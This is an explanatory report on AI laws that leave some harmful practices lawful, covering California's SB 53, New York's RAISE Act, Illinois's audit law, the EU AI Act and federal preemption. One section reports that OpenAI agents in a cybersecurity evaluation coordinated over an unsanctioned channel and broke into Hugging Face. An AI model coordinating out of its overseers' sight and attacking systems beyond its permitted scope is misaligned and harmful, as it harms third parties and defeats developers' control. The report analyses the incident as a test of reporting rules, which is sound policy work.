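# Supporting incomplete AI regulation that leaves some harmful practices lawful

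## What is an incomplete AI law, and what does supporting one involve?

Most proposed AI laws restrict some dangerous practices and leave others lawful, so people who want stronger protection have to decide whether to support them. Safety researchers, AI companies and advocacy groups have disagreed about this, most sharply in 2026, when the US Congress began to consider bills that would add duties for AI developers while limiting what states could require.

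In 2025, AI safety groups in California had to decide whether to endorse Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a bill to make the developers of the most capable AI models publish safety plans, without forbidding anyone to train or use any model. According to the official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), large developers would have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill set no particular standard for the explanation. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. A group that endorsed SB 53 would help turn voluntary safety plans into a legal duty, but it would also be publicly supporting a law that a company could satisfy with a poor plan.

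A partial law, such as SB 53, restricts some harmful practices in a field and leaves others lawful. A fuller law is a later or rival law that would also restrict those other practices. Nearly every statute is partial in some respect, so the label is not in itself a criticism, but a supporter needs to know which harmful practices the law leaves lawful.

### Five ways a law can be incomplete

An AI law can be incomplete because it covers only some harmful practices. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time falls outside that definition.

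A law may also fail to cover some companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing power would have no duties under these rules.

Incomplete laws also differ in the kind of duty they impose. A disclosure rule makes a developer give information to the public or the government, whereas a limit on conduct makes it take a precaution or stop doing something. Disclosure alone may achieve very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with the Californian law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. At the other end, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block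 unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Audits fall between the two, because an outsider checks the developer's precautions but the developer may be free to ignore the result. Bullock found this weakness in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

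Enforcement can be weak even where the duty is clear. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the lower maximum is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

Finally, a duty may start late. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits only from 2030, and legislators later removed the requirement.

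Supporters learn little from counting a law's gaps, because a narrow law with strong enforcement can prevent more harm than a broad one that nobody enforces.

### Silence and protection

In all these examples, the law does not mention the practice or the company, and other authorities keep whatever powers they had. A state legislature can still restrict the practice, and a court can still award damages to someone the practice injures.

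Other laws expressly protect what they leave unrestricted. A safe harbour does this by shielding a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For instance, a statute might bar lawsuits against a developer over harm from a model if the developer had published a safety plan for it. The public would then lose a legal remedy it had before.

A law can also protect a practice by barring other authorities from acting. SB 53 did this on a small scale by barring Californian cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 as a reworked version of part of their draft, would bar some state rules and also limit the federal government. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section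 Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on that ground.

This sort of protection can leave people worse off than no law at all. Suppose one state already requires independent audits of AI developers, and Congress then passes a law that requires only published safety plans. If the federal law doesn't address audits, the state's residents have both the audits and the plans. If it forbids states to require audits, the residents lose the required audits and gain only the plans, which may leave them less safe than before. People in a state with no AI law gain the plans in either case, but the second version prevents their legislature from requiring audits later.

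Something similar happened with tobacco. For decades, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, according to *Preemption*, a guide for public-health workers (Mermin, 2009). Only the federal government could regulate most of that advertising, and tobacco firms lobbied Congress and federal agencies to keep many forms of it lawful.

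### Preemption and sunset clauses

People in the United States are subject to both federal and state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can choose how much state law its laws preempt.

Floor preemption overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Mermin's example is the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal government but not looser ones. Ceiling preemption overrides both weaker and stronger state laws, so Mermin concedes that the name is somewhat misleading. Under the federal pesticide statute, for example, a state cannot require the word "poison" in red letters on a label unless the federal rules require exactly the same.

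Businesses tend to prefer a ceiling because it spares them from following many different state rules, while public-health advocates tend to prefer a floor. Mermin notes exceptions on both sides, including health professionals who would rather fight one federal battle than fifty state ones. A bill can switch from one to the other while the rest of it stays much the same. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act set a ceiling in three areas of AI safety. In November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a floor instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

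Courts sometimes find that a federal law preempts state law even when Congress did not say so. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, that a court may infer preemption where federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, or where a state law obstructs Congress's aims. For example, the Supreme Court has held that federal car-safety rules displaced certain injury claims under state law, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover those claims. Legislators who want to preserve state law can therefore add a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law from preemption. One type, the reverse of a safe harbour, keeps a company liable under state law even if it complies with the federal statute (Duke University, 2022).

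A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters need to check which part ends. If the whole law lapses, the developers' duties end too, but if only the preemption clause lapses, those duties continue and the states regain their power to add to them. The Great American AI Act took the second approach and limited its preemption to three years. That may still be a long time for this technology. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

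### The forms of support

Supporters' involvement varies widely and can start with drafting the law. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, which in California usually means that an outside group helps develop the bill and works to pass it.

Others endorse a text they did not write, sometimes while criticizing parts of it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, it said publicly that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

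A group that does not want to campaign on a bill can stay neutral, although some organisations draw finer distinctions. ACSA's *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010), which lists the positions an association of Californian school administrators can take on bills, separates "neutral" from "watch", where staff follow the bill in case amendments call for a position. It also separates "support" from "approve", which is for bills that the association likes but will not spend time on.

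The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations took an oppose-unless-amended position on SB 53, signaling to legislators that changes could end their opposition. In February 2026, by contrast, the White House opposed a Utah bill outright. It said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which would have required published safety plans, and called it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the state senate.

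Conditional support can mean that a group will back a bill only if legislators make named changes, or that it backs the bill now while publicly stating the gaps. Legislatures may record these two positions very differently. Under the California Senate Elections & Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, the committee's bill analyses list only support and opposition and omit conditional positions. The California State Senate's *Position Letters* applies the same rule in another committee and includes "Support if Amended" among the omitted positions. A group that sets conditions is therefore left off the list, while a group that endorses the bill and criticizes it in the same letter appears simply as a supporter. Practice varies, however, and the Assembly's analysis of SB 53 named the groups that opposed the bill unless amended.

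A group that endorses a bill early also has to keep reading it, because its support can stay on record after the text changes. The Senate elections committee assumes that a group's position is unchanged until a new letter arrives. The Assembly committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53, because the latest amendments had been printed only the week before. Over the bill's passage, amendments had removed its audits and cut its maximum penalty by nine-tenths.

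The choice also depends on who is making it. A researcher mostly offers a judgement, and can support some parts of a proposal while rejecting others. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, praised the duties in the Great American AI Act and rejected its preemption clause in the same essay. A company comments on rules that would bind it and its competitors. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so complying would probably have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a rival with no published plan.

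An advocacy group has members and allies to consider when it decides whether to support a partial law, which may help one ally at another's expense. The Great American AI Act proposed federal duties on catastrophic risk, which AI safety groups wanted. It contained no child-safety provisions, and Bullock thought it might override some state laws on children's use of chatbots. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, strongly opposed it. She said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

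### What to compare a bill with

The useful comparison for a partial law is with what would happen if the bill failed, because a supporter does not get to choose the ideal law. Existing state law, liability and the powers of the courts would still apply. In California in 2025, failure would have left the state without SB 53's duties, and the governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

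The same comparison can count against a bill. Bullock judged the draft Great American AI Act "net-negative as written" because it would override existing state laws and, more importantly, the stronger ones he expected states to pass between 2027 and 2029. He opposed it even though he thought its flawed audit and whistleblower provisions were at least marginally better than having no federal ones. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption of state laws in the FRONTIER Act, he called that bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

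In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock expected more improvised orders of this kind if Congress passed no law.

A supporter therefore has to forecast the alternative, and the forecast can change within months. In July 2026, the main alternatives to the FRONTIER Act were continued inaction in Congress and more state laws. In November, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan might advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. By December, the alternatives also included a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, though two of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered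 doubted that any comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

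## What have AI laws restricted so far, and have their gaps closed?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models since 2025, but none of these laws forbids a company to release a model because it is dangerous. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have done so, as would the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed. Illinois has since adopted a requirement for independent audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. The European Union bans more than any of these states, but it has postponed many of its other rules. Colorado replaced its AI law before the main duties took effect.

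### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The version the legislature passed would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year from 2026.

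The bill still left most decisions about precautions to the companies. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, pointed out that it did not prescribe any particular safety measure. Developers would have chosen their own, and a court could later have asked whether those choices were reasonable.

Legislators had also weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. They lowered the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and they stopped the Attorney General from seeking penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. After critics called the bill vague, its sponsors excluded cases where a model repeated information available elsewhere.

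Governor Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because it was incomplete. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He then set up a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

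SB 53 follows those recommendations, but it does not close the gap Newsom named. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. In the enacted text, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. Advocates who used the veto message to predict what Newsom would sign might have drafted a broader bill, but he signed a narrower one.

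SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of it. A frontier developer above the law's revenue threshold must publish a safety framework covering, for example, how it tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

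The strongest duty in SB 53 is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company promises not to release any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons and then releases one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. However, the company can change the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, but both these summaries and reports of safety incidents are exempt from public-records requests. Earlier versions of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also recorded that legislators removed contractors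 from the whistleblower protections and ended the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend such changes to the legislature.

Despite these cuts, a large coalition of civil-society groups, labour organisations and AI safety groups supported the bill. The statute adds to a developer's duties under other laws, so supporting it didn't mean giving up any existing legal remedy.

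### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred a developer from deploying a model that created such a risk, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Critical harm meant a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. According to Salib, the Attorney General could have sued for between $10 million and $30 million.

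Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the agreement that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

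The amendment replaced the original text entirely. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer bans deploying an unreasonably risky model. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It repeats California's finding that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but doesn't make due care a requirement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

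The amended act is nevertheless stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It must describe its safety practices "in detail". It also needs the state's agreement to depart from a quarterly schedule for its internal risk summaries, whereas under SB 53 a developer can set another reasonable schedule itself.

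New York's most important addition may be an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge large developers for its costs. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns them and whom the office can contact. From 2028, the office will recommend improvements to the act every year. California gave no agency a comparable role, so New York is better placed to notice gaps in its law, even though it removed the original bill's main limit on conduct.

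### Illinois's SB 315 and the question of audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

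Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor and the developer it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and may see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Its report must cover any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

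These audits check whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. If a developer publishes a weak framework and follows it, the auditor can find that the developer has substantially complied. An auditor who finds serious failures can recommend improvements but can't stop a release. If the developer broke its framework or skipped the audit, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even so, an outside expert with access to internal documents may find breaches that the state would otherwise miss, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to look for them.

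Illinois also protected its audits against weaker federal rules. All three states let a developer follow a federal standard instead of state rules if the state accepts that standard as equivalent. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal standard includes equivalent audits. This condition would not protect the act from a federal law that preempted it.

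According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A company selling in all three states will need an audit for Illinois, and may find it simplest to follow the audited practices everywhere. People in states without such a law might then benefit too, although their own governments could not enforce the duty.

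Californian legislators have also considered two bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a safe harbour, in the form of a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, as first drafted, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. Such a register could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not by itself require any developer to be audited.

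### Would the states have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation published that August by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The intrusion is a useful test of the reporting rules because the developer's controls failed and the victim was another company.

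SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, but all three define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The definition includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works) and loss of control of a frontier model, but in both cases only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which in practice means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If the intrusion injured nobody and did less damage than that, as appears to be the case, OpenAI did not have to report it on any of these grounds.

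The last part of the definition doesn't require any injury or damage. A developer must report a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The statutes do not define "deceptive techniques". Agents that coordinate through an unauthorized channel might be deceiving their developer, but a model can also get past a barrier without misleading anyone, for example by finding a flaw in the software that isolates it.

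The laws also make an exception for behaviour that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. This probably wouldn't help OpenAI here, because a hacking test is meant to measure hacking, not whether the model will deceive the company. It is less clear whether the agents' conduct showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous cyberattacks are among the dangers that the laws list, and an agent that attacks a real company without permission has shown that it might attack a more important target. But an attack on Hugging Face is much less dangerous than one on a power grid, so the duty to report was arguable at best.

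The developer makes this judgement first and may be the only party with the relevant facts. If it decides that an event falls outside the definition, the state may never find out that there was a decision to make. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the event met the definition, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it in California, and would have had until about 23 July under the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois if those had been in force.

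Under the original RAISE Act, a report would probably have been mandatory. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a wider definition that covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. The agents' conduct seems to fit both descriptions. The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt or deceived. SB 1047 had used much the same definition. SB 53 was once broader too, since the Assembly committee recorded that amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

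The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois speeds up reports of events that meet the definition but doesn't extend reporting to other events, so it closes a smaller gap than it may appear to. The revised federal FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico story cited by Lau and colleagues.

California might still have learned something in other ways. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using these models internally, it had to send the state a summary, though possibly months later. An employee responsible for managing such risks could also have told the Attorney General, with legal protection, if they reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

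The table compares the enacted laws with the stronger texts that came before them.

| Text | Bars release of an unreasonably risky model | Independent audits | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Hugging Face report required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeat violations | Probably |
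| SB 53 (in force 2026) | No | None | 15 days | $1 million | Arguable |
| RAISE as first passed (2025) | Yes | In earlier drafts | 72 hours | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | Probably |
| RAISE as amended (in force 2027) | No | None | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Arguable |
| SB 315 (in force 2027) | No | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Arguable |

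### The European Union's bans and exceptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright, unlike the American state laws on frontier models. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation, social scoring, and the mass collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It also prohibits police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places.

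Many of these bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban on live use doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but the technology remains lawful in many other settings.

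The EU AI Act's largest exclusion is for military, defence and national-security uses. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for these purposes, even if a private company operates them. An intelligence agency could use a system that Article 5 would forbid to the police, as long as it did so only for national security. The EU leaves these practices to national law, so member states can still restrict their own agencies. They can also pass stricter laws than the Act's on the use of facial recognition in public.

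Civil-society groups had worked for years to get stronger bans, and some condemned the final text. The European Parliament had supported a full ban on live facial recognition in public in 2023, but gave it up in negotiations with national governments. When the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, called it "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". European Digital Rights, a network of advocacy groups, concluded that the Act had failed to set a gold standard for human rights. These groups criticised the Act even though they had helped to shape it. Their verdict was much harsher than the SB 53 coalition's, although the EU had banned far more than California. The European groups had come close to winning a ban they wanted, whereas in California the veto of SB 1047 had already lowered expectations.

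In 2026 the EU delayed some of the Act's protections and added others. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, include risk management and human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some now start on 2 December 2027 and others, mainly for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, on 2 August 2028. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system therefore has to wait at least 16 months longer for these safeguards. The Omnibus also added bans aimed at AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

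It is also unclear whether the EU's incident rules would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can include serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which might cover a theft of personal data. The EU doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so its threshold is lower than in the American states. However, the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's duty to report could therefore depend on whether the agents used a released model and how much harm they did.

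### Colorado's reversal

Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later with a narrower one. The original law dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used these systems would also have had to assess the systems' effects. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

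xAI and the US Justice Department both filed lawsuits over the law. Colorado rewrote it before any court had ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. The new law relies mainly on notices. A notice can tell a job applicant that a company is using AI to assess her, but it doesn't make the company test the system for bias. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Because the change came before the June start date, the original duties never applied to anyone.

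This is evidence that a legislature can narrow an AI law after passing it, as well as add to it. It is unclear how much the lawsuits affected the outcome. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024 and had asked legislators to revise it, so he might have accepted a narrower version anyway. The two years of delay may also have given opponents time to organise before anyone had benefited from the law and had a reason to defend it.

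### Did the earlier laws lead to the later ones?

The earlier laws clearly influenced the wording of the later ones. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois copied many of its definitions almost word for word. Salib had suggested in June 2025 that if New York enacted the RAISE Act, other states might follow it, since copying its provisions would be much easier than writing incompatible ones. New York itself later adopted much of California's weaker text.

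When states copy a law, they can copy its gaps along with its protections. New York and then Illinois adopted the narrow definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. In New York, it replaced a broader definition that the legislature had already passed. SB 53 thus gave Hochul a model for a weaker RAISE Act that was easy to defend, since companies could follow similar rules in both states. Without SB 53, she might still have demanded similar cuts, or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. But people who supported SB 53 as a first step should count this possible effect on New York among its drawbacks.

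Illinois is the best example of later legislators narrowing a gap. Its law builds on the Californian and New York texts and adds the audits that both lacked. The earlier laws may have made this stronger one easier to pass, because legislators could present it as a small change to rules that companies already followed. Illinois may equally have wanted audits for its own reasons and borrowed the rest to save time. AI systems had also become much more capable since 2024, which could have increased support for regulation in all three states. The Hugging Face intrusion can't explain the Illinois law, because Pritzker signed it several days before the attack began.

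These explanations are very hard to separate with only three such laws, all signed by Democratic governors within ten months. Utah's bill to require published safety plans died in early 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, so California's example was not enough to get similar rules passed everywhere. A stronger test would compare states that were equally likely to regulate AI but differed in whether they had already passed a weak law, but there are too few states to do this yet.

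It is also too early to tell how much the narrower gaps matter in practice. California's emergency office is due to begin its annual reports on safety incidents in January 2027, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

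## How should the gain from a partial law be weighed against its costs?

In June 2025, while New York's original RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, the law professor Peter Salib argued that many people worried about AI catastrophes agreed that some law was needed but opposed each actual bill because of its flaws. He said they were comparing bills with an ideal law instead of with what was likely to pass.

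### Salib's test for rejecting an imperfect bill

Salib thought it made sense to reject such a bill only if the critic could describe a better one and had reason to believe that Congress would offer it. He was answering Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, three writers on AI policy who had objected that terms such as "unreasonable" were vague, that state officials might lack the resources to enforce the law well, and that it might burden small developers more than large ones. Salib granted much of this but replied that people could say the same about almost any law, so a critic who treated these objections as decisive would never support any.

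He also saw no sign that a better bill was coming. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. He thought most proposed AI bills were badly written, so he expected any replacement for the RAISE Act to be worse.

Salib's opponents wanted less state regulation, but his test applies equally to someone who thinks a bill is too weak. An advocate who prefers a licensing system for frontier models should be able to explain how it would work and why legislators might pass it.

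Part of his argument applies less easily to people who want more regulation. He pointed out that Congress could still preempt bad state laws if they multiplied, so his opponents risked little by letting one state act first. People who want more regulation have a similar reassurance only if the partial law lets legislators add to it. SB 53 does, but a federal law with ceiling preemption would bar states from adding to it, and only Congress could undo that.

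Salib was also defending a version of the RAISE Act that banned deploying unreasonably risky models. That ban was later removed, so someone who accepted his argument in June 2025 would have had to reconsider in December whether the law was still good enough.

By December 2026, advocates could easily describe a better federal law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force. It would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety.

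It is less clear that this better law could have passed. The Democrats' new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and a bill can remain before Congress for years with little chance of passing. Supporters therefore need to estimate how likely the better law is, as well as how much better it would be. Even a small chance may be worth waiting for if the improvement is large enough.

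### What a weak law can achieve, and what it costs

A weak law probably has little direct effect on catastrophic risk. Mandatory tests might catch a dangerous model before its release, and requiring developers to publish their safety plans lets outsiders criticise them. But most leading developers already publish such plans, and a company that has to obey its own plan may write a vaguer one.

Weak laws may do more good by making danger visible. If companies must report incidents and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to learn of an alarming event in time to respond. How much a law helps here depends on its details, as shown by the doubt over whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

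A weak law can also build administrative capacity. A government can't restrict the training of dangerous models if it doesn't know which companies can train them, and it can't enforce technical rules without staff who understand them. New York's new office will already be in place if the state later adopts stricter rules.

Supporters have to weigh these benefits against the time they spend on a partial law. An advocacy group has few staff, and legislators will take only so many meetings about AI, so months spent on a disclosure bill can't go toward a stronger one. This matters most to people who think that only strong measures, such as an international ban on superintelligent AI, would prevent a catastrophe.

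A weak law may also reduce public support for a stronger one, since legislators can point to the rules they have just passed and argue that no more are needed. But passing a weak law may also get legislators used to regulating AI and make them more willing to do it again. Experiments and the history of other fields give some evidence on which effect is stronger.

Partial regulation also risks making one party see AI safety as the other party's cause. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly told agencies to work with AI companies to study the problem, and Salib called it "quite light-touch". President Trump still rescinded it as one of his first acts in office. Some advocates believe the order made Republicans more hostile to AI safety, though Trump might have rejected any policy of Biden's.

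Most of these drawbacks are much smaller for a group that only endorses a bill than for one that campaigns for it. A public statement takes a few hours, while a campaign can take up most of a small group's year. A group can therefore consistently endorse a weak bill and still spend nearly all its effort on stronger measures. An endorsement may do real harm, however, if the bill would preempt state law or if a stronger bill is competing for the same votes. When groups endorsed SB 53 in 2025, no stronger Californian bill on catastrophic risk was competing with it, so their statements took no votes away from one.

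### A two-period calculation

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose legislators can pass a partial law now and may pass a fuller law in a later period. Relative to the status quo, the partial law does an amount of good *b* in each period, and the fuller law does a larger amount *B*. The later period has a weight *L*, which is above 1 if that period matters more because it lasts longer or because AI will be more dangerous by then. The fuller law passes with probability *p1* if the partial law already exists and *p0* if it doesn't.

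If the partial law passes, it does *b* of good now. Later, people get either the fuller law or the continuing benefit of the partial one, so the expected total is:

*b* + *L*[*p1* *B* + (1 − *p1*)*b*]

If supporters hold out, they get nothing now and have only the chance of the fuller law later, which is worth *L* × *p0* × *B*. The partial law is therefore the better choice when:

*b* + *L*(1 − *p1*)*b* > *L*(*p0* − *p1*)*B*

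The left side is the good the partial law does now, plus the good it does later if the fuller law never comes. The right side is the loss from making the fuller law less likely. If the partial law doesn't make the fuller law less likely, the right side is zero or negative, and any partial law with a positive *b* is worth having. Holding out therefore makes sense only if *p0* is higher than *p1* or *b* is negative.

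For example, let *b* be 2, *B* be 10 and *L* be 3, and suppose the fuller law has a 20 per cent chance of passing after the partial one. The partial law is then worth 12.8 in total. Holding out is worth 30 times *p0*, so it is better only if *p0* is above about 43 per cent. To justify holding out, supporters would have to believe that passing the partial law would cut the fuller law's chances by more than half.

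The table shows how this break-even point changes with the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI bill.

| Case | *b* | *L* | *p1* | Holding out wins if *p0* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 3 | 20% | 43% |
| The partial law bars a fuller one throughout | 2 | 3 | 0% | 27% |
| The partial law does very little | 0.2 | 3 | 20% | 22% |
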